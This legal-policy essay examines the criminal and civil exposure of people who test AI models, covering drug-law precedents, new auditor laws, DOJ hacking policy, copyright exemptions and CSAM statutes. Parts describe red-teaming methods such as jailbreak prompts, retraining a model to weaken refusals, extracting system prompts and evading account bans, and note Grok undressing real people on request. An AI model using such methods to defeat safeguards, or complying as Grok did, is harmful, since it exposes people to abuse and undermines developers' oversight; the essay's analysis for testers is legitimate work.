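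The arrangement lets people who are allowed to know the secrets judge the answers. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, after a year of testing, the agency drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list in a form it could share with Anthropic's staff, and the company used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones.

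Anthropic and the agency then had to test the classifier without sharing secrets or customers' conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some not, and the agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. With real users, it wrongly flagged some conversations, such as discussions of news from the Middle East. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and few outsiders could verify them.

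The method gives a company useful safeguards without requiring its staff to hold restricted data. It does much less for independent evaluators. Zhang and Henderson write that private conversations with officials may work for a few big laboratories, but smaller developers will need a clear process for getting their models tested. A university researcher who doubts a company's claims needs such a process even more, because she has no model of her own to offer the government.

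The US government has since pushed for closer ties between its national laboratories and the leading AI companies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* traces this to the 2025 AI Action Plan and a budget law of the same year. But the main aim is to speed up science, and a research partnership doesn't by itself give an outside evaluator permission to test anything.

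### Tests of DNA suppliers and of AI models' biology

Sections 175 and 175c cover biological material, and section 175 also covers delivery systems. They do not make information secret from the moment it is created. An evaluator who asks a language model difficult biology questions and scores the answers possesses no agent or toxin. Her main legal risk under these sections would be knowingly helping someone else make a weapon, for instance by passing on the answers.

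The legal position changes when volunteers try to carry out a procedure in a laboratory with a model's help, because whoever runs the study possesses the materials they use. Using harmless substitutes, as in the Nevada plant, avoids the problem. If the study needs a dangerous agent, section 175 protects bona fide research with a reasonable quantity, though other laboratory rules may still apply.

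Tests of gene-synthesis screening raise both kinds of question. Some companies make DNA to order, and they can screen each order to avoid supplying part of a dangerous germ. A tester can check the screening software by giving it a set of digital sequences and counting how many it flags. This test produces no DNA, so the tester possesses nothing that section 175 forbids.

She learns more by placing a real order, because a company's staff may overlook a warning from its software. But if the order gets through, she may receive something the law counts as a biological agent. The U.S. Code defines that term to include a synthesised component of a microorganism if the component can cause disease. She can argue that her purpose was protective, and she will be more convincing if she chose harmless material, ordered very little and arranged the test with someone senior at the company. The safest test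 stops the order before anyone makes the DNA.

None of that would protect her if she ordered the smallpox virus. Under section 175c, neither the company's consent nor her wish to improve its screening matters. Even if the company refused the order, as she hoped, prosecutors might still treat it as an attempt, which carries a minimum sentence of 25 years. She could reasonably argue that the order was not an attempt because she never intended to obtain the virus. A sensible tester would ask the Secretary for authority first, or test the screening with something else.

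## Does a professional licence or an official request protect the person who tests?

A scientist with the Secretary's authority may handle smallpox because Congress wrote that exception into the ban. Drug law makes a similar exception for far more people, forbidding nearly everyone to supply certain drugs but permitting licensed professionals to supply them as part of their work. A century of prosecutions of doctors shows how much such a licence protects its holder. The new American laws on AI auditors give them a recognised status, and sometimes access to a company's records, but no permission to do what the criminal law forbids.

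### Four tablets in Spokane

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Linder v. United States* (1925) concerned Charles Linder, a doctor who gave Ida Casey one tablet of morphine and three of cocaine. He knew that she was addicted, and according to the indictment she had no other illness that required the drugs. The Harrison Narcotic Act of 1914 generally allowed people to supply such drugs only in response to a written order on an official form, but it exempted registered doctors who supplied a patient "in the course of his professional practice only".

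The trial judge told the jury to convict if Linder had meant to satisfy Casey's craving, and to acquit if he had honestly believed she had cancer or a stomach ulcer. The jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed because it considered addiction an illness too. A doctor who in good faith gave an addict a few tablets to relieve the effects of addiction could be practising medicine. But the Court warned that a "mere pretense" of practice would not legalise forbidden sales.

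In *Webb v. United States* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to call a doctor's order a "prescription" when its only purpose was to keep an addict comfortable. *Linder* confined that ruling to doctors who sold drugs in bulk under cover of their profession. The quantity mattered a good deal. In another case before *Linder*, a doctor had prescribed about three thousand ordinary doses for one known addict, and the Court thought this enough to rule out genuine treatment. If an AI evaluator had a similar licence, a court would probably compare the number of forbidden outputs she produced with the number she needed to answer her question.

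In *Linder*, the Court also relied on a constitutional argument that would rarely help her. The Harrison Act was formally a tax, and the Court thought Congress had no power to control medical practice directly, so it read the Act narrowly to keep it constitutional.

The Act also protected the people around the doctor. Its ban on possession did not apply to employees of registered people, nurses under a doctor's supervision, warehousemen, carriers and officials who had drugs because of their duties. Most of these have equivalents in an evaluator's work, such as a research assistant or the cloud company that stores her files. Congress covered the doctor's helpers in one paragraph, but a court that implied an exemption for "evaluators" would have to decide one by one whether it also covered the people and companies that help them.

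### What the doctor has to know

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which replaced the Harrison Act, forbids "knowingly or intentionally" distributing a controlled drug "except as authorized". Under a federal regulation, a prescription is valid only if a doctor issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice.

In *United States v. Moore* (1975), the Supreme Court read a registered doctor's authority as limited to "professional practice or research", so registration didn't allow doctors to supply drugs for any purpose they liked. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), a dispute over assisted suicide, the Court called the regulation's wording ambiguous. A doctor could therefore misjudge where professional practice ended without realising it. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Court decided whether such a doctor is a criminal.

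Juries convicted two licensed doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, of prescribing drugs unlawfully, and Ruan was sentenced to more than 20 years in prison and Kahn to 25. Ruan had asked the judge to tell the jury that the government must prove he *knew* his prescriptions were outside his authority. The judge refused, and told the jury to consider whether Ruan had acted in good faith by generally accepted medical standards.

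The Supreme Court set aside the appeal rulings against both men. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for six justices, held that once a doctor produces evidence that she was authorised, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she knowingly or intentionally acted without authority. The Court sent Ruan's and Kahn's cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the men were innocent. Those courts had to decide whether the jury instructions had been adequate and, if not, whether the error had affected the verdicts.

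Breyer's main reason was that authorisation often separates a crime from useful work. People usually want doctors to prescribe the drugs their patients need, and a prescription becomes wrongful when the doctor lacks authority to write it. He also worried that a vague rule with heavy penalties would deter doctors from lawful treatment close to the legal limit. Thorn's engineer gave a similar reason for his organisation's caution about red-teaming.

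The government objected that bad doctors would avoid conviction by claiming eccentric views about what they could prescribe. Breyer replied that prosecutors can prove knowledge from the circumstances, and that the regulation gives juries objective standards to compare with the doctor's story. An evaluator's test plan could provide a similar standard. If it allowed fifty attempts and she made thousands, a jury might well infer that she knew she had gone beyond what was allowed.

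Three justices agreed with the result but not with this reasoning, as *Ruan v. United States* (Larkin, 2023) also describes. Justice Samuel Alito would have protected any doctor who believed in good faith that a prescription was a valid means of pursuing a medical purpose. He wrote that a careless doctor is still acting as a doctor, though a bad one. But he regarded authorisation as a defence to the crime, and thought the majority had made a "conceptual mistake" in applying the word "knowingly" to it.

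*Ruan* would be very useful to an evaluator under a law with similar wording. It is much less useful under a ban that has no authorisation clause for "knowingly" to apply to. Section 2252A, the American law on CSAM, has no exception for authorised testing. An evaluator who believes that it must make an exception for people like her has made a mistake about the law, which is ordinarily no excuse.

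One precedent Breyer relied on, *X-Citement Video*, concerned a law against knowingly transporting or receiving videos of minors engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ruan* that "knowingly" applied to the clause about the use of a minor because that clause separated innocent people from guilty ones. That reading protects someone who doesn't know what a file contains, but not an evaluator who prompted a model for that content.

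### The cannabis cooperative

The doctor's exception does not cover every drug. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a California cooperative's argument that medical necessity allowed it to supply marijuana to patients.

The Congressional Research Service's *Marijuana for Medical Purposes* explains that Congress had put marijuana in Schedule I, a category for drugs with no currently accepted medical use. The Court concluded that Congress could hardly have intended a medical necessity defence for such a drug, even in states that allow patients to use it. The Act's only exception for Schedule I drugs was government-approved research. The patients may have needed marijuana, but the Court did not weigh that need against the ban because Congress had already decided the question.

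An AI law could rule out a necessity defence in the same way. If a legislature declared that a certain capability had no legitimate use and set up a programme of approved research into it, an evaluator outside the programme who pleaded necessity would be asking the court to overrule both decisions. If the ban included neither, she could argue that *Oakland Cannabis* depended on a choice Congress had made about marijuana, and that no legislature had made the equivalent choice about testing.

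The ruling covered growing and distributing marijuana. Doyle (2005), in another edition of the same report, notes that the Court left open whether necessity might excuse possession. That gives slightly more room to argue necessity to an evaluator who finds illegal pictures in a training dataset and keeps them for the police. It helps little if the evaluator prompts a model for new pictures, since making them is closer to growing the drug than to possessing it.

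### Necessity, public authority and official assurances

*Necessity* excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater and immediate harm when she has no lawful way of preventing it. Pre-release testing seldom qualifies, because the harm is not immediate and the company can lawfully avoid it by delaying the release. Delay may be expensive, and a rival may release something worse in the meantime, but courts don't usually treat commercial pressure as an emergency.

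An evaluator is in a somewhat better position if the model is already public and people are abusing it. She might say that she had to test a proposed fix within hours, but a prosecutor would ask why she didn't call the police or test the fix on lawful material first.

The *public authority* defence protects a person who commits an otherwise criminal act at the direction of an official with the power to permit it. The usual example is an informer who buys drugs on police instructions. The official must generally have that power in fact, because an officer who only appears to have it cannot suspend a criminal law. The instruction must also cover the act. Kirby's warrant met this requirement, but the court order that Boland relied on did not.

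A request for AI testing often doesn't name the forbidden act and comes from a body with no power to permit it. For example, a government research institute with no authority over the criminal law might ask a laboratory to "evaluate a model's safeguards". A careful laboratory would ask the official to name both the act and the legal power to permit it, because an official who can't name the power probably doesn't have it.

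*Reliance on an official's assurance*, which American lawyers often call entrapment by estoppel, applies when an official gives an answer about the law rather than an order. A person asks the authority responsible for a law whether her plan is legal, receives a clear yes, and acts on it. Convicting her would be unfair even if the answer was wrong. But she must have disclosed the important facts, and her reliance must be reasonable. The answer must also come from the government that prosecutes her, because a state official generally can't bind federal prosecutors.

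Prosecutors didn't answer Boland's call, and their silence gave him no assurance to rely on. The Justice Department's 2008 opinion on viruses related to smallpox is a better model, since it was written, specific and came from the department that prosecutes the offence. But it was a reply to another government department, and few private evaluators could obtain anything like it. An evaluator can more easily get advice from her own lawyer, though that doesn't count as an official assurance. Under a law worded like the Controlled Substances Act, the advice might still help to show that she did not know she lacked authority.

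### Who has to prove it?

The prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, but the defendant may have to prove a defence. Alito wrote in *Ruan* that under the common law the defendant had to prove "all ... circumstances of justification, excuse or alleviation", and that courts presume Congress kept this rule unless a statute shows otherwise. A defendant who bears this burden usually has to show that the defence is more likely true than not. The Constitution forbids putting the burden on the defendant only where the defence contradicts an element of the crime.

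The Harrison Act followed the old rule and put "the burden of proof" of an exemption on the defendant, but the 1970 Act refers only to "the burden of going forward with the evidence". The majority in *Ruan* took this to mean that the doctor must produce some evidence of her authority, and the government must then disprove it. Alito thought nothing in the Act justified such a heavy burden on the government, and complained that neither side had briefed the question.

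These rules matter most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If an evaluator pleads necessity and has to prove it, a jury that can't decide whether her test was necessary should convict her. If the law instead excepts authorised testing and follows *Ruan*, a jury that can't decide whether she knew she lacked authority should acquit her. Legislators who write "except as authorised" into a ban may therefore give testers considerably more protection than the words suggest, provided that some other rule authorises testing.

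### What the new laws give AI auditors

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to pay for an independent audit each year. This requirement might seem to create a licensed tester. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it begins in January 2028 and applies to companies that train the models that need the most computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million.

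The auditor must be competent, neither she nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and her fee can't depend on the result. In return, she gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the company may require her to read them on its premises and take no copies.

The auditor's task is to check whether the company has complied with the Act, including its published safety framework. She can do much of this by reading test records and interviewing staff. The Act requires the framework to describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test. If she produced something illegal, she would therefore struggle to argue, as Kirby could, that one law had ordered her to do what another forbade. The catastrophic risks in the Act involve weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by an unsupervised model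 and loss of control, so it also gives her no reason to test for illegal images.

Two provisions of the Illinois Act make allowances for testing, and both spare the *developer* certain duties. The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone primarily for research or evaluation, and a model's deception of its developer doesn't count as a safety incident if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the whole Act and lists civil penalties and whistleblower protection, but no immunity for auditors. The Act also creates no private right to sue, but that only prevents private lawsuits under the Act itself, not prosecution under another law.

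California enacted two laws on the subject in September 2026. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a lapse in cybersecurity.

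Nobody has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A good audit may therefore help the developer who paid for it, but the law has no clause that excuses the organisation for anything it does while testing. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Those standards help clients decide whom to trust, but they do not determine what an auditor may lawfully make or possess.

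An evaluator could still argue that these laws imply an exemption. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the California law as a framework for assessing potential safety risks. She might say that a state that designates people to find out whether models are dangerous cannot have meant to punish them for doing so. This argument has some force against a vague state ban but is weak against a clear one, because she can assess many risks without breaking any law. It fails against a federal ban for the same reason that Ohio's exception failed to protect Boland.

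The European Union's AI Act gives some testers more official backing. Under Article 92, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models on its behalf, and it can request access to a model, including its source code. An appointed expert can show that a public body asked for the evaluation. But the article is about getting access from the company. It doesn't expressly permit an expert to make material that a member state's criminal law prohibits, so she would need to find that permission in national law.

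### The auditor and the academic

Suppose a registered auditor and an unregistered academic run the same test on an image model. Each retrains a copy so that it stops refusing requests, uses it to generate ten illegal pictures of children, keeps them encrypted and reports the failure to the company.

Under section 2252A their legal positions are nearly identical. Registration is not a defence, and the section's own narrow defence does not cover as many as ten pictures. The auditor has some practical advantages. The company has given her access, so she has broken no computer-crime law, and a prosecutor may be more willing to believe her account of why she did it. But she may find it harder to claim ignorance, since courts held Boland's expertise against him.

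Registration would matter just as little under a ban that depended on purpose. If the law allowed bona fide research, as section 175 does for biological agents, the academic would be as safe as the auditor. Registration would be evidence of purpose, but a good research protocol might be just as convincing.

If the legislature instead copied drug law, it would forbid anyone to knowingly make such pictures "except as authorised", and a regulation would authorise registered auditors to make them for a legitimate safety purpose in the usual course of testing. Britain's provision for designated testers is closer to this than anything in the Illinois or California laws. Once the auditor produced her registration and test plan, the rule in *Ruan* would require the government to prove that she knew she was acting outside her authority.

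The academic has no registration, but she might show that her university's ethics committee approved the work and that she honestly thought its approval was enough. *Ruan* doesn't settle whether that would help her, because both doctors in the case had licences and the dispute was about how they used them. A court could easily decide that she had offered no evidence of authorisation, and the government would then have nothing to disprove.

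A legislature could avoid this result by letting universities register. California's definition of an "AI auditor" already includes academic institutions, but only when they audit "on behalf of a third party". An academic who tests a model on her own initiative, perhaps because she doubts the audit its maker paid for, would still not be covered.

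## What is a regulator's or prosecutor's promise of restraint worth?

An academic without a registration may still have an official's promise not to take action against people like her, or a company's promise not to sue. Such promises are easier to obtain than a statute. The best-known American example is a Justice Department policy on computer crime, which only partly fits AI testing.

### What the Justice Department promised in 2022

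The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told prosecutors not to use it against good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research fairly tightly. The researcher must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone. She must also use what she learns primarily to make that class of device or online service, or its users, safer. Someone who hunts for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify, even if he calls it research.

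The policy also rules out charges for some trivial conduct, such as merely violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service. A paying customer who ignores an AI company's ban on safety testing therefore has little to fear from federal prosecutors under this Act. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) describes an exception for contracts that completely close off particular files, folders or accounts. The department also still wants to pursue people who have no permission to use a computer at all, and a researcher who returns under another name after the company bans her looks more like one of them.

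Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any charge under the Act. If the section advises against a charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes need approval, so a single zealous prosecutor can't easily ignore the policy. But prosecutors decide whether the researcher met the definition, and Crowell & Moring warns that prosecutors may see the facts differently from even a well-intentioned researcher.

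### Does the policy cover AI research?

The definition suits a bug that lets an intruder read other people's email, and it suits some AI failures too. An evaluator who gets a model to explain how to make a toxin can reasonably say she has found a flaw in its safeguards. That is harder to say of a model that gives worse housing advice to black users. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers also test for discrimination, inaccuracy and fake intimate imagery, and that this work may not count as "security" or "safety".

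The last part of the definition also poses a problem. It refers to the safety of a service and its users, but the person in a fake nude picture may never have used the service that made it. An evaluator would have to argue that fixing the fault makes the service itself safer. That seems right, but it is not obviously what the department meant.

The department's computer-crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024, stressing the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the department later announced that it was exploring protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for people who disclose AI flaws. An evaluator can't rely on that announcement, and unless she can point to a published change, she should assume that the 2022 definition still sets the limit. The department has since archived its 2022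 press release with a warning that the information may be outdated. Archiving the release does not repeal the policy, but she should check the current Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, before relying on the policy.

Even a generous extension of the policy would cover only one statute. The policy does not mention section 2252A, so it does not protect an evaluator whose test produces an illegal picture of a child.

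### The request for a copyright exemption

AI researchers have also asked for formal permission, in the form of three-year exemptions from section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks. The Librarian of Congress grants these exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder their lawful uses over the next three years, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024).

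Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Others then asked for a wider one covering all harmful outputs, including sexual imagery. They included HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. A group of academics, including several of Longpre's co-authors, supported the wider request. In a joint letter with the academics, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) insisted that filters, rate limits and blocked outputs were barriers that researchers actually met.

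The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the objections to the exemption. The organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that it would let people break into disc players that happened to contain AI. Other opponents said the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of service, which the Office had no power to change. A lawyer for the creative industries told the hearing that "nothing else is going to matter" if fear of breaking those terms was stopping projects.

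The Register largely agreed with that last argument. She thought the research was valuable and probably non-infringing, but recommended that the Librarian refuse the exemption, and the Librarian did. An AI company can close a researcher's account whether or not section 1201 applies to the research. The researchers' own examples supported this. In one study, the team left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main tests partly because its maker, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated attempts to defeat the safeguards. In another, Midjourney banned a researcher who was showing that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. He opened two more accounts and lost those as well, but still finished the project. Neither example showed that anyone had given up a test for fear of section 1201.

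This standard is hard to meet because a researcher who drops a project out of fear publishes nothing that her supporters can cite. The Register didn't require them to produce a threatening letter from a lawyer, but she wanted at least one concrete case. They could have supplied a signed account of an abandoned project.

She also worried that an exemption could do harm "by implying that non-exempted uses violate section 1201 when they likely do not". This is the *expressio unius* problem from the legislator's side, since an express exemption for one group of testers can make the law look stricter for everybody else.

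### Jailbreaks that break no lock

The refusal was useful to researchers because the Register considered their usual methods one by one and explained why these probably don't violate section 1201.

A researcher who opens a new account after a ban uses a valid password. Most trial courts that have considered the question hold that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. Hacking the login system would be different.

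Rate limits stop a user from sending too many requests too quickly. The Register thought such a limit does not "control access" in the legal sense, because users comply by refraining from doing something rather than by supplying a key. A researcher who programs her computer to wait longer after each refusal is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. Some researchers also switch between internet addresses to avoid the limit. The Register also doubted this was circumvention, but said she had little evidence about it.

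The safeguards on a model's answers include filters, hidden instructions and training that teaches the model to refuse. A digital lock normally opens only for someone with the right key, but the Register found that an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get past these safeguards, so they don't work like locks. A *jailbreak prompt*, one written to get a forbidden answer, goes through the same system as any other prompt. The Register thought a claim against someone who retrained a model to weaken its refusals would also face several difficulties, partly because harmless retraining sometimes weakens them by accident.

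For a researcher, the Register's conclusions are better than a promise not to prosecute, because if her method isn't circumvention, a company that sues her under section 1201 should lose too. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, describe the council's campaign for this clarification and present the outcome as good news for red-teamers. Their summary is firmer than the Register's own words, though. She wrote repeatedly that she was judging only the record in front of her, which she called "thin" in places.

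NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these requests, supported an exemption and had already disagreed with her on one point. It agreed that new accounts and rate limits fall outside section 1201, but thought that a researcher who used a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's *system prompt*, the hidden instructions from its developer, would be bypassing an access control. That distinction makes some sense, because the system prompt is an existing text that the company is keeping from the researcher, while most jailbreaks get the model to write something new. A judge could adopt it, since courts interpret the statute for themselves and the Ninth Circuit has already treated one monitoring program as an access control.

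NTIA also asked the Register to interpret the existing exemption for security research to cover some AI work. She declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. Her refusal matters beyond copyright because the Justice Department took its 2022 definition of good-faith research from her 2021 recommendation. If she had accepted that a biased or infringing output could be a "security flaw or vulnerability", an evaluator could have cited that interpretation to a prosecutor.

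The U.S. Copyright Office opened the next round, the *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, in June 2026 and stopped accepting petitions on 24 August. On 28 October the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. It also grouped that disputed renewal and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their first evidence by 7 December 2026, and the renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

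The renewal would keep the security exemption in place. But it covers only devices the researcher lawfully acquired or systems whose owner or operator has authorised the work, so it does little for someone testing a company's chatbot without permission. The Register wrote in 2024 that she would have "significant reservations" about dropping the authorisation condition. Running a large model costs money, and she thought unauthorised testing might affect a company's ability to offer the public free or cheap access.

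### An export control that nearly caught bug reports

In one case from export law, officials wrote a broad rule and then added exceptions for testers. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict certain technology connected with *intrusion software*, which is designed to defeat a device's protections and then take its data or change how its programs run. The countries wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments.

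The new control also covered technology for developing such software. Security researchers objected that this could include the explanation they send to a foreign software maker to show that a flaw is real. Waiting for an export licence would delay the fix. The European Union applied the control from the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, but held off adopting it after researchers and companies protested.

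In December 2017 the countries exempted technology shared for *vulnerability disclosure*, which includes finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, and analysing it with them. They also exempted technology shared to respond to cyberattacks. The United States adopted the controls and these exemptions in a rule published in 2021, which added a licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports.

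An AI evaluator might need the disclosure exception if she tests whether a model can write working attacks on software and it produces one against a program made in another country. The exception lets her tell the program's maker how the attack works without first applying for a licence. She doesn't need to be a registered professional, because the exception depends on what she shares, with whom and why. A legislature could take the same approach to AI safeguards by letting anyone explain a new jailbreak to the developer who can fix it.

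The exception is also more secure than the Justice Department's policy because it is part of the rules, so an exporter who falls within it does not violate them. But the exception came four years after the first control, and researchers in Europe spent most of that time under the original rule, relying on officials to apply it sensibly.

### What AI companies have promised

A company can promise not to sue a researcher or close her account. Longpre and colleagues studied how far seven developers made such promises in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They compared the companies' usage policies, researcher access programmes, protections for people who report flaws, and treatment of suspended users.

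Several of the companies already had safe harbours for traditional security research, such as finding ways into customers' accounts, but these often didn't cover tests of what a model could be made to say or draw. Some companies also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made the promise much weaker when the researcher would need it. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

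Longpre and colleagues asked the companies for two commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow ordinary rules for disclosing flaws. The second, which they called a technical safe harbour, would protect those people's accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers so that a company could not exclude its critics. Anyone the company suspended could appeal.

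The second commitment may matter more in daily work. The U.S. Copyright Office quoted the paper's warning that legal protection does not stop a company from suspending an account. The paper observed that independent evaluation was concentrated on Meta's models because researchers could download and test them without losing access. But the Register found little support for the paper's claim that suspensions quickly cost researchers hundreds of dollars.

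Companies have since started paying for some of these tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered selected researchers bounties for finding one prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards against misuse of biology. Participants have clear permission and may earn a lot of money. But the company chooses the question and the researchers, and it may require them to keep the results confidential. A researcher who thinks the company is asking the wrong question gets no protection from such a programme.

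Companies can withdraw or rewrite these offers at short notice, so a researcher should save a dated copy of the terms before she starts. She should also check whether they cover her method and the kind of output she expects, because permission to look for security bugs may not include permission to generate fake nudes.

If a company promises to let a researcher test a system, she doesn't break an access ban as long as she stays within the limits of that promise. A prosecutor's promise can't give her that permission. The company's promise still doesn't protect her under an output ban.

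### Who can still act against her?

The Justice Department's policy binds only federal prosecutors. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets people sue if they suffer enough damage or loss, and *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), a comment from the digital-rights group EFF, notes that the policy does not prevent these lawsuits. Boland's agreement with federal prosecutors likewise did not prevent the girls' lawsuit.

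State prosecutors can also ignore the policy, and EFF considers some state anti-hacking laws broader than the federal one. Since AI companies' customers live in every state, a researcher may not know which state's law someone will use against her. One company's promise also doesn't bind another. If a developer runs its model on another company's cloud service, the cloud company has its own rules about what people may do with its machines.

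If federal prosecutors charge a researcher anyway, she can't use the policy as a defence in court, according to legal experts cited by Krebs on Security. She might argue that she relied on an official's assurance, but the department has said only that it won't charge her conduct, not that the conduct is lawful. She would probably do better to show the prosecutor's superiors that she met the definition before the case reaches a judge.

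The promise also may not last. The 2022 policy replaced one from 2014 and took effect the day the department announced it, so a later Attorney General could replace it just as quickly. In 2011 prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz over downloading academic articles in bulk. Crowell & Moring think the department might view his case differently under the 2022 policy, but another change of policy could reverse that.

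A new policy could affect tests that a researcher has already finished. Prosecutors generally have five years to charge a federal crime, which is longer than a presidential term, so a researcher who ran a test under one administration could face charges under the next, even if officials had encouraged the work at the time. She could fairly complain that this was unjust, but the old policy gave her no legal right to hold the government to it.

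## Is it lawful in the United States to test whether a model produces banned material?

The 2022 policy covers hacking but does not extend to images. When Mithani looked into the issue in September 2025, no federal protection existed for companies or researchers who test whether an image model can produce CSAM. An evaluator whose test produces such an image has probably broken federal law, although how clearly depends on what the image shows.

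### Which pictures does federal law forbid?

In a podcast, Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, Riana Pfefferkorn describes three categories in the federal definition.

The first is material made with a real child. An evaluator may come across it by accident, because image models can reproduce pictures from their training data. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, reports that investigators have found CSAM in datasets used to train popular models.

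The second is a morphed image of an identifiable child, like Boland's exhibits. A test of an image editor falls in this category if the evaluator uploads a real child's photograph and the editor undresses the child. Someone might want to run that test because of what happened with the chatbot Grok. After its maker, xAI, announced an image-editing feature on Christmas Eve 2025, users asked Grok to strip real women and children down to bikinis or worse, and it often did, as Pfefferkorn (2026) recounts in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. Asking only for swimwear doesn't guarantee that an evaluator stays within the law. *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, notes that CSAM need not involve nudity. Courts use a set of factors called the Dost test to decide whether a picture of a clothed child is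 sexually exploitative.

The third category covers images "indistinguishable" from real abuse, and it may be unconstitutional. After the Supreme Court struck down the ban on virtual images in *Ashcroft*, Congress replaced the old wording, which covered pictures that "appear to be" of a minor, with a phrase from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's separate opinion. Some senators warned that the new wording was just as unconstitutional. Pfefferkorn also doubts that it is constitutional, and she thinks nobody had challenged it in twenty years because cheap software could not make convincing fakes.

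Congress's other response was section 1466A. Traverse Legal says it covers computer-generated images and even traditional artwork, but only if they are obscene. Under the *Miller* test, a jury considers whether the work as a whole appeals to a sexual interest, whether it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Purely virtual material that is not obscene under this test is protected speech. But a Lawfare article says that sexually explicit images of children are obscene "with only narrow exceptions", such as a journalist's photograph of a war crime.

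An evaluator would struggle to defend her picture on the ground that it has scientific value, because the jury judges the work itself, and the value of a red-team test lies in the failure rate it helps to measure, not in the picture. A 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects people who merely keep obscene material at home would also help her little, because she has made the picture and usually works on a company's computers.

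She also may not know which category she is in. According to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, one platform employee told Pfefferkorn and a colleague that even with significant effort it is extremely hard to tell whether an AI-generated image is wholly synthetic or uses a real child's likeness.

An evaluator's practical risk may be smaller than the statutes suggest. Pfefferkorn says prosecutors have seldom used the obscenity statute, because they must satisfy a jury on all three parts of the *Miller* test. They often find real abuse images on the same person's devices and bring charges over those instead. An evaluator should have no such images, so a case against her would have to rest on the synthetic ones. But prosecutors do bring such cases, and Traverse Legal cites *United States v. Anderegg* as a prosecution under section 1466A over AI-generated images.

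### Why the defence for two pictures doesn't fit testing

Section 2252A's narrow defence protects someone with fewer than three images who promptly destroys or reports them. An evaluator could try to stay within it by stopping after the second image, but she would learn very little about how often the model produces them. If she sent 10,000 prompts and got two images, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one in 41,000 to one in 1,400. The company could not tell from a second test of the same size whether its fix had halved the rate or doubled it.

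The tester may also find it hard to stop before the model produces a third picture, because automated tests may run thousands of prompts before anyone looks at the results. She also loses the defence if she shows a picture to the engineer who has to fix the fault. The defence applies only to a charge of possession, so a prosecutor could instead charge her with receiving the same file.

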